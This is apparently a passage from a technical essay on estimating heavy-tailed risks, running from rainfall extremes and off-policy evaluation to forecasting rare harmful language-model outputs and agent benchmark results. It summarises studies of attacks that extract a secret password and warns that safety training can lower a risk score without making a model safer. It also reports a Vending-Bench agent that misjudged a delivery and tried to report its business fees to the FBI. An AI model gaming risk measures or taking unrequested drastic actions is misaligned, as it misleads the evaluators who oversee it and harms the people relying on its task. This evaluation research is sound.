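The largest daily rainfall of each year approximately follows a generalized extreme value distribution, which has the same ξ as the GPD for individual days. By tradition, hydrologists have often used the Gumbel distribution, the special case in which ξ is 0. Most of the error came from assuming that ξ is 0. Estimating ξ from the data shortens the return period about 4,000-fold, while all the other changes together shorten it about 33-fold.

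The third model averages the probability of the event over all plausible parameter values. This usually raises the estimate, because the heaviest plausible tails contribute most to the average. For the Pareto loss with α = 1.5, the chance of losing more than 10,000 is one in a million. Using the previous section's low estimate of ξ, 0.48, the chance would be about one in 60 million, and using the high estimate, 0.85, it would be about one in 95,000. These two probabilities average one in 190,000.

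Coles and Pericchi's two-season model implies a return period of 131 years for such a day, or about a one in three chance in 50 years. They built the model after the disaster, when they already knew that earlier estimates had been far too low, so this is not a forecast. Including the 1999 data shortens the return period to 70 years.

There is also a selection effect, because people study the places where estimates failed. With 10,000 weather stations and 50 years of records at each, we would expect about 117 events with a true return period of 4,280 years, but only 0.03 with a return period of 17.6 million years. Selection therefore does not explain why the Gumbel estimate failed.

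The same assumption failed elsewhere in the region. When Hurricane Mitch struck Nicaragua in 1998, the water flowing into Lake Managua was more than double the previous record. For that inflow, Sisson and colleagues calculate a return period of about 824,000 years with a Gumbel distribution, 916 years with an estimated ξ and 311 years with averaging. In Puerto Rico, an official 1961 estimate put the 100-year daily rainfall near Ponce at 12 to 14 inches, but more than 22 inches fell there in October 1985.

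More flexible models can also give estimates that are too high. Using 35 years of rainfall data from San Juan airport, the averaged model estimates a 1,000-year daily total of 1,404 millimetres, compared with 312 for the Gumbel model. Hydrologists told Sisson and colleagues that totals that large might be physically unrealistic, and building to withstand them might cost too much.

*A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (2012) gives two reasons why standard models failed in Venezuela. They described the tail inaccurately, and they dealt poorly with clusters of extreme days, such as 14–16 December. The paper finds that a mixture of several types of extreme rainfall, in proportions that change with the seasons, explains the data better. A single curve fitted to the whole year blends these types, although one of them may produce nearly all the largest totals.

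### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

A company may test a language model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users who send billions. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but the simulation loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried extrapolation instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

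Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some queries may have a p of one in a million and others one in a trillion, and this shows how close each came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues convert p into a score,

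ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1. A query corresponds to a run here, and its score to the loss.

They then take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score, and fit a straight line. They extend the line to estimate the score that one query in 10,000 or one in 90,000 should exceed. A straight line on this plot is an exponential tail, so the method sets ξ to 0 for ψ rather than for p. The Gumbel model used in Venezuela also set ξ to 0.

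On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−12), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−9). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^(−6.75) for one query in 10,000 and about 10^(−5.1) for one in 100,000. If the value for one query in 1,000 had been 10^(−8), the forecast for one in 100,000 would be about 10^(−3.6), roughly 30 times as high.

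To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. For four models, they measured the probability that each query would produce one specified harmful answer. They fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

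The forecasts from the top ten scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. The log-normal method underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the forecasts from the top ten scores. It uses every score, so ordinary queries largely determine its tail estimates.

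An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is high for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If 72% of the errors were below 1, the remaining 28% must have averaged more than 3, a factor of over 1,000. Forecasts of this kind are therefore often useful but occasionally very wrong, and Jones and colleagues don't provide error ranges that would help an evaluator distinguish the useful forecasts from the very wrong ones.

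They also forecast other quantities and tested how often a model picked an undesirable option in multiple-choice questions when given different background instructions. The table gives average errors on the same logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
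| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Undesirable choices: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Undesirable choices: share of instructions with p above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors for undesirable choices were very small partly because the task was easier. The model had only two options, so the highest probabilities were often already large and could not rise much further. When no instructions in the evaluation set had raised p above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal method.

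The same caution applies to a smaller experiment in which Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling 100 or more answers to each query. The extrapolations had an average error of only 0.17, but assuming that the highest p would not rise gave an error of just 0.47.

Evaluators usually want to make a decision, so it matters whether forecasts can rank two options. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous query with a given computing budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the same model. When the true probabilities differed more than 100-fold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

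In all these tests, the evaluation queries and the later queries came from the same source, and no target was more than 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this. They also warn that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Later tests of the same forecast

The method did worse on queries from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to 85,601 prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of 11 models, they fitted the line to the top ten scores from 44 prompts, and repeated this 200 times for each target size. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some target size. At the worst size for each model, the true probability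 was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three causes. The first is chance, since the ten highest scores vary from one evaluation set to the next. This tends to make forecasts slightly too high, because the method treats the highest scores as more common than they typically are. That may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Second, the tail may bend away from a straight line, which can cause errors in either direction. Third, the evaluation set may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low.

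They created this last problem deliberately in a game where a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of containing at least one, compared with 94% for a set of 891. When they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the later prompts from the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

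Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual highest scores. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password game. For a policy that moves through a grid while avoiding traps, the error fell 14-fold, but training the policy simply to perform better reduced it by about as much. On the toxic prompts, an earlier version of the method made the models' replies useless, and a gentler version reduced the error about threefold. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that the training may lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for instance if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply.

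Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each of 7,725 queries, and used a random 30% of the queries to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy. The remaining queries were only 2.3 times as numerous as the sample, and because the full set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, nearly every request among them also appeared in the sample with different wording.

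Their work does address another weakness of the original forecasts. Those forecasts mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, but a model can give the same information in many different words. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests that more precise estimates of p for individual queries could improve the forecasts. However, better estimates of p cannot make up for kinds of query that are missing from the evaluation set.

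### What separated good forecasts from bad

The appendix to Jones and colleagues' paper reports two extrapolations that covered almost the same relative distance and used ten scores each, but had different errors. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 gave an average error of 2.15, while going from 1,000 to 90,000 gave 1.21. The second error was probably smaller because the data were better. The top ten of 1,000 queries are the top 1%, while the top ten of 100 are the top 10% and include fairly ordinary queries. Schwarzer and Niekum's ten scores from 44 prompts were the top 23%.

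With 1,000 evaluation queries, the distance of extrapolation made little difference. The average error was 1.29 for a target of 10,000 queries, about the same as for 90,000. This comparison is rough because the larger targets left enough queries for only one test per model and kind of information. Distance mattered a great deal in the Danish data, but the nearest target in that case lay within the records.

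Precision is limited in every case by the number of observations above the threshold, k. Under Bobbia and colleagues' condition, ln(s) should be small compared with √k, where s is how many times rarer the target is than the threshold. For McNeil's one-in-10,000 loss with a threshold of 10 million, ln(s) is 6.2 and √k is 10.4. For a forecast from 1,000 queries to 90,000, ln(s) is 6.8 and √k is 3.2. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error for the share of queries above a set level, which suggests that much of the error came from chance. Using more than ten scores from the same set would also reduce this noise, but with the usual risk of bias.

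More exceedances don't help if they come from the wrong conditions or the wrong mechanism. A longer record of ordinary storms would have made the Gumbel estimate for Venezuela more precise but not much more accurate. In the password game, the mild attacks contained little information about the optimized ones.

An evaluator with 1,000 runs of a policy can do this kind of test by repeatedly choosing 100 runs at random, fitting the tail to them, and forecasting the largest loss among the other 900. If the forecasts are regularly too low, the method is unsuitable for that policy. The method would probably have failed this test on the toxic prompts, but it would pass on the risky policy whenever the 1,000 runs happened to contain no disaster.

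## Estimating a new policy's tail from old records

The methods described so far need runs of the policy under evaluation. A hospital cannot try an untested dosing policy on thousands of patients to find out how badly it can go wrong, and a lender cannot issue thousands of loans just to learn which ones fail. But both usually have records of an older policy. Most research on off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate only the new policy's mean outcome. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* how to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes.

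### Reweighting the loss distribution

Each recorded run gets an importance weight w, which here is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The behaviour of patients or borrowers does not appear in the weight, because it depends on the actions and not on which policy chose them. For n recorded runs, the estimate is

P(L > x) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all runs with losses above x.

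Repeating this for every x gives the whole curve, from which the evaluator can read any quantile or calculate the CVaR. Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased at every x and that the whole curve converges to the true one.

Suppose a lender's old policy gave a large loan to a random 10% of applicants and a small loan to the rest. The new policy would give large loans to 50%. A large loan has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a small one has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

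| | Recorded loans | Defaults | Loss per default | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 900 | 18 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Large loans | 100 | 4 | 100 | 5 |

In the records, 0.4% of loans lose 100 and 1.8% lose 10, so the old policy has a 99% quantile of 10 and a 95% CVaR of 11.6. For the new policy, the weighted share of loans that lose 100 is 4 × 5/1,000 = 2%, and the share that lose 10 is 18 × 0.56/1,000 = 1%. The 99% quantile rises to 100 and the 95% CVaR to 42.

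The estimate of 2% depends on only four defaults and has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. With 1,000 loans issued under the new policy, the standard error would be 0.44 points. Five old records therefore give about as much information about this risk as one new loan.

The weights add up to n only on average, so the estimated probabilities can add up to more or less than 1. A common correction divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. This usually makes the estimate less variable but introduces a bias that disappears only as records accumulate. With only one record, for example, the weight cancels out and the estimate describes the old policy.

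### Confidence bands

The estimate of P(L > x) at any loss x is an average, so a confidence interval for an average applies to it. Chandak and colleagues calculate these intervals at several values of x and divide the permitted chance of error among them. Because P(L > x) never rises as x increases, the intervals also limit it between those values, forming a band around the whole curve. To bound a quantile or a CVaR, the evaluator finds the worst curve that fits inside the band. All these bounds hold at once because they come from the same band.

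In the lending example, take the single value x = 10. With four defaults in 1,000 records, the true default rate could be as high as 0.91% at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the weight of 5 gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the chance that a loan under the new policy loses more than 10. Because this is below 5%, the 95% quantile is at most 10. The 95% CVaR could be as high as 92 if no loan can lose more than 100, and about 915 if a loan could lose 1,000. As in a direct test, an upper bound on CVaR requires a known maximum loss.

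Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes treatment simulator, a recommendation system and a navigation task. The estimates were accurate for the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR, but the guaranteed bounds on CVaR needed more data than those on the median to become narrow. Bootstrap intervals were much narrower but had no guarantee.

The guarantee also requires the old policy's action probabilities. Software can log these, but human decision-makers rarely know their own. An evaluator can estimate them from the records, but then the bounds are only approximate. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked especially ill, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, high doses will seem more dangerous than they are.

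Conditions may have changed since the records were made. If the change can alter any probability on the curve by at most ε, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by ε on both sides. A small ε matters little for the median, but it matters in the tail, where ε = 1% leaves the maximum loss as the only upper bound on the 99% quantile.

### When the weights are heavy-tailed

In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of weighting methods across the sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show how quickly weights become unstable in long runs. If the ratios at each step are independent and similar, the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of steps. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by this average to estimate how many direct runs they are worth. For a single lending decision, the average is 2.78, so 1,000 records are worth about 360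 direct runs. For runs of five such decisions, they are worth about six, and for runs of ten, less than one.

Weights can have infinite variance even for a single decision. Suppose the old policy approved large loans with a probability b that varied evenly between 0 and 1 across applicants, while the new policy approves all of them. An approved loan has a weight of 1/b, and the chance that a record's weight exceeds x is 1/(2x²), a power law with α = 2, so the variance is infinite.

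The problem is worse if the applicants the old policy usually rejected are the ones who cause the largest losses. Suppose the loss on a large loan is b^(−1/2). Losses under the new policy then have a tail index of 2, but the weighted losses in the old records have an index of only 4/3, because the largest losses also have the largest weights. Making the estimated mean ten times as accurate takes 10,000 times as many old records, compared with slightly more than 100 times as many runs of the new policy itself.

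Quantiles lose much of their robustness too. Each run in a direct test of 1,000 runs represents 0.1% of the distribution, but a record with a weight of 50 among 1,000 old records represents 5%. If that record also has the largest loss, its loss is the estimate of every quantile above the 95% level.

Most sets of records also give too low an estimate, as do most accelerated tests that leave out a kind of failure. If the old policy took some action once in 1,000 runs, the new policy always takes it, and the action causes a disaster 1% of the time, then about 90% of sets of 10,000 records will include no disaster from that action, and the estimated risk will be zero.

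### Actions the old policy never took

If the old policy never took an action, reweighting its records cannot reveal that action's consequences. Suppose 2% of the new policy's loans are of a type that the lender has never issued. The weighted formula leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that they lose nothing. For any quantile above the 98% level, the records then give no upper bound except the maximum possible loss.

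The weights contain a clue because they average 0.98 instead of 1. But in 1,000 records like the lender's, the average weight varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the shortfall would go unnoticed. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the shortfall altogether. A better check, which requires no outcome data, is to apply the new policy to the recorded applicants and count how often it chooses something the old policy could not have chosen.

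Small gaps in the records add up over longer runs. If the new policy has a 0.5% probability of taking an unrecorded kind of action at each of 20 steps, almost 10% of its runs include at least one such action. Runs that avoid the gap can still occur under both policies, and the evaluator can reweight them, so Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that a gap at one step leaves the two policies with no runs in common.

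The survey also describes methods that bound the missing part by assuming that average outcomes change gradually between similar cases. This assumption is reasonable for many averages, but much less so for disasters, which may begin abruptly when a dose or a loan exceeds some limit.

### The log-sum-exponential estimator

Several methods make weighted averages more stable by reducing the influence of extreme values. The one that Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025) propose in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* replaces the average of the weighted rewards z with

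(1/λ) × ln(the average of e^(λz)), where λ is below 0.

For a very large z, e^(λz) is almost 0, so an enormous value has hardly more influence than a large one. As λ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

Behnamnia and colleagues illustrate the estimator with a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a mean of 1, the example loss divided by 3. With λ = −0.1 and samples of ten values, the mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 1.54 for the plain average. Their published variances for larger samples fall too slowly to be right. Every e^(λz) lies between 0 and 1, so the variance must shrink roughly as 1/n. It should be about 0.001 for 1,000 values, but they report 0.034.

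However, the bias does not shrink with more data while λ stays fixed. On the scale of the example loss, the log-sum-exponential estimator converges to 2.5 instead of 3. The plain average of 1,000 runs is typically near 2.9, so it is usually closer to the true value. The log-sum-exponential estimator still has the smaller squared error because it avoids the plain average's occasional enormous overestimates.

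Underestimating large values is cautious for rewards but not for losses. A policy that loses 2,000 once in 1,000 runs and nothing otherwise has a mean loss of 2, but with λ = −0.1 the formula gives 0.01, and it would still give 0.01 if the rare loss were 2 million. A positive λ would give large losses more influence, but the average of e^(λL) would then be infinite for every Pareto loss. The estimator is therefore useful for stabilizing an estimate of average reward, but not for finding a dangerous tail.

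### Quantile estimates from neural networks

Another approach models the outcomes as well as weighting them. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Off-Policy Evaluation via Deep Conditional Generative Learning*, train a neural network to predict the distribution of outcomes for each situation and action. They use it to simulate what the new policy would do, then correct the result with the weighted records. The estimated quantile converges to the true one if either the action probabilities or the outcome model is right.

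They also estimate the mean by averaging many estimated quantiles. In tests with 2,500 records and Student-t noise, the mean squared error at α = 1.2 was 0.006, compared with 0.595 for the standard estimator. At α = 2 it was about half the standard estimator's, and at α = 4 there was almost no difference. As in the tests of ROAM, the noise was symmetric, so leaving out the extremes on both sides caused no bias.

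For one-sided losses, however, an average of quantiles can be too low. Averaging the 999 quantiles from 0.1% to 99.9% gives 2.76 for the example loss, even if every quantile is exactly right, because the average leaves out most of the worst 0.1% of runs. The same effect seems to have appeared when Xu and colleagues estimated the results of four advertising policies on a short-video platform from about 5,400 users and compared the estimates with an online test. For all four policies, the averages of 999 quantiles were below the true values and about 0.02 lower than the standard estimates. They were still slightly more accurate than the standard estimates for three of the policies, because they varied less.

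Xu and colleagues report that their 95% intervals contained the true quantile between 91% and 96% of the time, but they give these rates only for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The rates provide little evidence about the 99% quantile, where there are far fewer records. Their network also models the outcome in each situation as a mixture of normal distributions, which cannot have a power-law tail.

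A more recent method avoids multiplying weights over long runs. In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a network takes a situation, an action and a quantile level as inputs and predicts the total future reward at that level. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a recorded step, with its reward and the situation that followed.
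2. Let the new policy choose the next action.
3. Draw a random quantile level and use the previous version of the network to generate a future total from that point.
4. Add the recorded reward to this total, discounting the future part, and adjust the network by the pinball loss.

The old policy still has to cover the situations and actions that matter. Kuang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, learning the whole distribution needs about as much data as standard methods need for the mean. But their main proof assumes bounded rewards, and the extension they discuss covers only light tails. They also measure error by the average distance between the true and estimated quantiles, so an error of 0.1 could mean that one run in 10,000 loses 1,000 more than estimated.

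In a one-step test with 3,200 samples and Student-t rewards with α = 2, the mean squared error of the estimated mean was 0.0009, compared with 0.0113 for a standard network. The error was also six times smaller with normal rewards and 13 times smaller at α = 10, so heavy tails do not explain most of this twelvefold improvement. On a simulated pole-balancing task, the estimated distribution became less accurate as the old policy acted at random more often. Kuang and colleagues also compared four treatment policies for sepsis using hospital records, but nobody knows how those policies would have performed.

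### Extreme quantile treatment effects

None of these methods estimates losses much larger than those on record. To do that, statisticians combine weighting with tail extrapolation. They estimate an extreme quantile treatment effect, which is the difference between a quantile far in the tail if everyone received a treatment and the same quantile if nobody did. These two cases correspond to policies that always or never take a certain action.

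One such method, which Deuber and colleagues published in 2024, is a weighted version of Hill's estimator:

ξ̂ = (1/k) × the sum of w × ln(L/u) over treated cases with losses above u.

Here w is 1 divided by the probability of treatment, and u is the weighted quantile that a fraction k/n of losses would exceed if everyone were treated. The evaluator uses Weissman's formula to extend the tail beyond u, does the same for untreated cases, and subtracts one estimate from the other.

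Li and Castro-Camilo (2026), in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, instead fit the tail with a GPD, which also allows light tails, and combine this fit with the weighted records in a single equation. Both methods assume overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of receiving either treatment. They also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that treating one case does not affect another.

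Li and Castro-Camilo simulated datasets of 1,000 records each. The table shows the average error, with the root-mean-square error in brackets, when the treated losses had α = 2 and the untreated losses had α = 3.

| Loss exceeded once in | True difference | Weighted quantile, no extrapolation | Weighted Hill estimator | Li and Castro-Camilo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | 10.3 | +1.2 (11.5) | +0.5 (7.5) | −2.1 (7.3) |
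| 1,000 cases | 27.6 | +8.7 (74) | +4.4 (29) | −10.8 (20) |
| 1,400 cases | 33.4 | +0.8 (73) | +6.4 (37) | −16.5 (24) |

Their method has the smallest root-mean-square error at every level. But at the most extreme level it understates the added danger of the treatment by about half on average, while the Hill estimator overstates it by 19%. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a dangerous tail might prefer the Hill estimator despite its larger error.

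The simulations were also fairly easy. Every case had a 25% to 75% chance of treatment, so no weight exceeded 4, and the rarest target was only slightly rarer than one event in the full set of records. When Li and Castro-Camilo used wrong models of who received treatment, the estimates remained usable, although the mean squared error rose by up to 55%. Those models had the wrong form, but no important influence was missing from the data.

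They then applied the method to heavy seven-day rainfall at 23 Austrian weather stations, with 1995 to 2020 as the treatment period and 1950 to 1980 as the control. They adjusted for air pressure, wind and other features of atmospheric circulation. At Aspang, for example, all three methods in the table estimated a slight decrease in the 99% quantile, but every interval included zero.

### Tail indices that differ between groups

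An average effect can hide large differences between people, so Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate extreme quantiles for people with particular characteristics. They assume overlap, no hidden confounders, power-law tails, and far quantiles that are linear functions of the characteristics. These assumptions imply that the tail index cannot vary with the characteristics, so an evaluator can estimate it from everyone's records together.

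To see why, suppose a characteristic runs from 0 to 1, and losses have α = 3 at one end and α = 1.5 at the other. Because the quantiles are linear in the characteristic, each quantile for people between the ends is a weighted average of the same quantile at the two ends. Far enough into the tail, the heavier-tailed end dominates this average, so everyone except those exactly at the lighter-tailed end has α = 1.5.

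That exception matters for yes-or-no characteristics, where everyone is at one end or the other. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the linear assumption allows the two groups to have different tail indices. If one group has α = 3 and the evaluator uses the other group's index of 1.5 to extrapolate from one case in 20 to one in 100,000, the estimate is about 17 times too high. An index estimated from both groups together may also imply too light a tail for the more dangerous group.

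In their simulations, estimating the tail index from everyone's records was more stable in small samples, but estimating it separately for given characteristics became better as samples grew. In their analysis of a long-running US survey, the estimated effect of college education on very high hourly wages was larger in the Northeast and for people with higher test scores, and it grew at more extreme quantiles. Living in the Northeast is a yes-or-no characteristic, so the assumption of a shared tail index needs checking there.

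### What records of a given size can support

Li and Castro-Camilo distinguish extreme levels by how many of the n records are expected to lie beyond them. If there are many, weighting works without a tail model. If there are only a few, the weighted quantile is unstable, and if there are practically none, the evaluator has to extrapolate. For a new policy, however, the relevant sample size is the number of records in which the old policy acted as the new one would, rather than n.

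The table assumes 10,000 records of single decisions, a new policy that always takes a certain action, and an old policy that took it at random with the probability shown. The third column gives the rarest loss level for which the largest relevant loss is an upper bound at 95% confidence. The last column gives the rarest level that Hill's method can estimate to within a factor of two, if losses are exactly Pareto with α = 1.5 and the evaluator uses the top 5%.

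| Old policy took the action in | Relevant records | Upper bound without a tail model | Estimate within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 10% of cases | 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 850 |
| 1% of cases | 100 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 65 |

The last row is rough because it uses only five exceedances. These figures are also optimistic for most real records, where the probability of the action varies between cases, runs contain several decisions, and the tail is not exactly Pareto.

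Ten thousand records can support a reasonable estimate of a one-in-10,000 loss if the old policy often did what the new one would do, but not if it did so in only 1% of cases. At that rate, collecting more records under the old policy is slow, because 90,000 more cases would add only about 900 relevant records. Deliberately taking the new policy's action in 900 randomly chosen cases would add as many, but whoever runs the trial has to accept the losses it causes.

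## Whether the choice of measure changes which learned policy looks best

Researchers can compare policies on as many simulated runs as they like, because simulated losses harm nobody. In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin compared two neural networks that hedge a stock option this way. The policies looked equally good on ordinary runs but very different on extreme ones.

### Two hedging policies

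The seller of the option collects a fee at the start, when the share price is 100, and after 63 trading days owes any amount by which the price exceeds 140. To offset the risk, the policy chooses each day how many shares to hold. Its loss is what the seller still owes after subtracting the fee and the profit on the shares. The simulated price usually moves gradually, but in about one run in 40 it jumps, typically by about half.

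Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained both networks, which had the same design, on the same simulated price paths to minimize the 99.9% CVaR. The only difference was how they estimated the CVaR during training. They averaged the worst recorded losses for the first network and used a fitted generalized Pareto tail for the second.

They then tested both policies on 100,000 new paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, where the option costs its seller more than about 80 before hedging. Collecting those 3,000 paths requires simulating about 3 million.

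| | Ordinary paths, first policy | Ordinary paths, second policy | Extreme paths, first policy | Extreme paths, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95% quantile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest loss | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The difference on extreme paths has little effect on the mean because these paths are so rare. They add 0.001 × 17.49, or 0.017, to the first policy's overall mean and 0.010 to the second's. The difference also has little effect on the 95% quantile, since extreme paths make up only a fiftieth of the runs beyond that quantile.

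Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the extreme results don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. They selected the paths by how much the option paid, and a policy may have its largest losses on other paths. A policy that holds many shares, for instance, does well when the price jumps but loses money when it falls. In a separate comparison with four training runs per method, both methods had about the same 99.9% CVaR on ordinary paths. If that is also true of the two policies in the table, the second must lose more than the first on some of the less extreme paths.

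The two halves of the table are also hard to reconcile. Among 100,000 ordinary paths, about 100 should be extreme, and the first policy should lose more than 49 on about five of those. Its largest recorded loss was 50.09, and a maximum that low would occur by chance in only about one test in 100.

The second method did better on extreme paths at all four sizes of training set, from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. If each result depended only on luck in training, one method or the other would do better at all four sizes about one time in eight. In a simpler problem with a known best policy, both methods reached that policy in similar ways. The evidence that the estimate of CVaR matters therefore comes from one simulated market, where the jumps have a lighter tail than a power law.

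An earlier version of the method, which Davar, Godin and Garrido published in 2025, had to recalculate the estimate once for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a large network. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a fitted tail as a constraint instead. The policy maximizes reward while keeping its mean cost plus a high quantile of the fitted excess within a limit. During training it exceeded the limit less often than the comparison methods, at a similar reward. But the tail is fitted to all costs above the mean, which is a low threshold for such a fit. Gao, Zhou and colleagues also multiply each cost by its importance weight when they reuse runs from older versions of the policy. This works for estimating a mean but distorts the tail, because a cost of 10 with a weight of 5 enters the fit as one cost of 50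 instead of five costs of 10.

### Best, average and worst runs of AI agents

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models by having each run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and could send up to 2,000 messages. Its score was its final net worth, including unsold stock.

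| | Average of five runs | Worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average, but its worst run only tied with Gemini 1.5 Flash's, and both were well below the human's result. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs, which must have averaged about $3,400. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to stock the machine, tried to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

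Five runs contain little information about a tail. The worst of five typically falls at about the worst 13% of the distribution, and five runs have only a 5% chance of including any of the worst 1%. The comparison with the human is also unfair, as Backlund and Petersson point out, because each model had five runs and the human had one. Even if the human's results varied exactly as Sonnet's did, the human's single run would beat the worst of Sonnet's five runs five times in six.

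The simulation also limits losses, because it ends soon after the agent runs out of money. An agent can lose little more than its starting $500, and Sonnet's worst run lost only $24. A real business can lose much more than its starting cash, for example through a lawsuit or a bad contract. In the benchmark, only gains can be very large, so a few excellent runs can determine the average.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It ranks models by their average bank balance over five runs. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

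The $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 means little because the leaderboard gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181, respectively. Opus 5 also seems to vary more from run to run, so ranking the models by their worst runs, which the leaderboard does not list, could easily reverse their order. Andon Labs also offers a geometric mean, which gives low balances more influence. For example, two runs that end with $1,000 and $9,000 have an ordinary average of $5,000 but a geometric mean of $3,000.

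*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) ranks models by their best run. It gives each model $1 million and three attempts to run a simulated software company for 500 days.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |

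GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second by best run. It also does well on average, with $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero, compared with at most $0.37 million for Qwen 3.7 Max. Qwen had a better worst run than the three models that rank above it by best run, although it lost more than 60% of the starting money even in its best run. An owner of many such companies would choose Sol over Qwen, but an owner of only one might reasonably choose neither. A fixed set of rules, with settings chosen by a search, ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the models.

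All the attempts used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's random events. The bankruptcies therefore reflect differences in what the models did, and provide little evidence of how the models would perform in a different market.

### Reliability scores for agents

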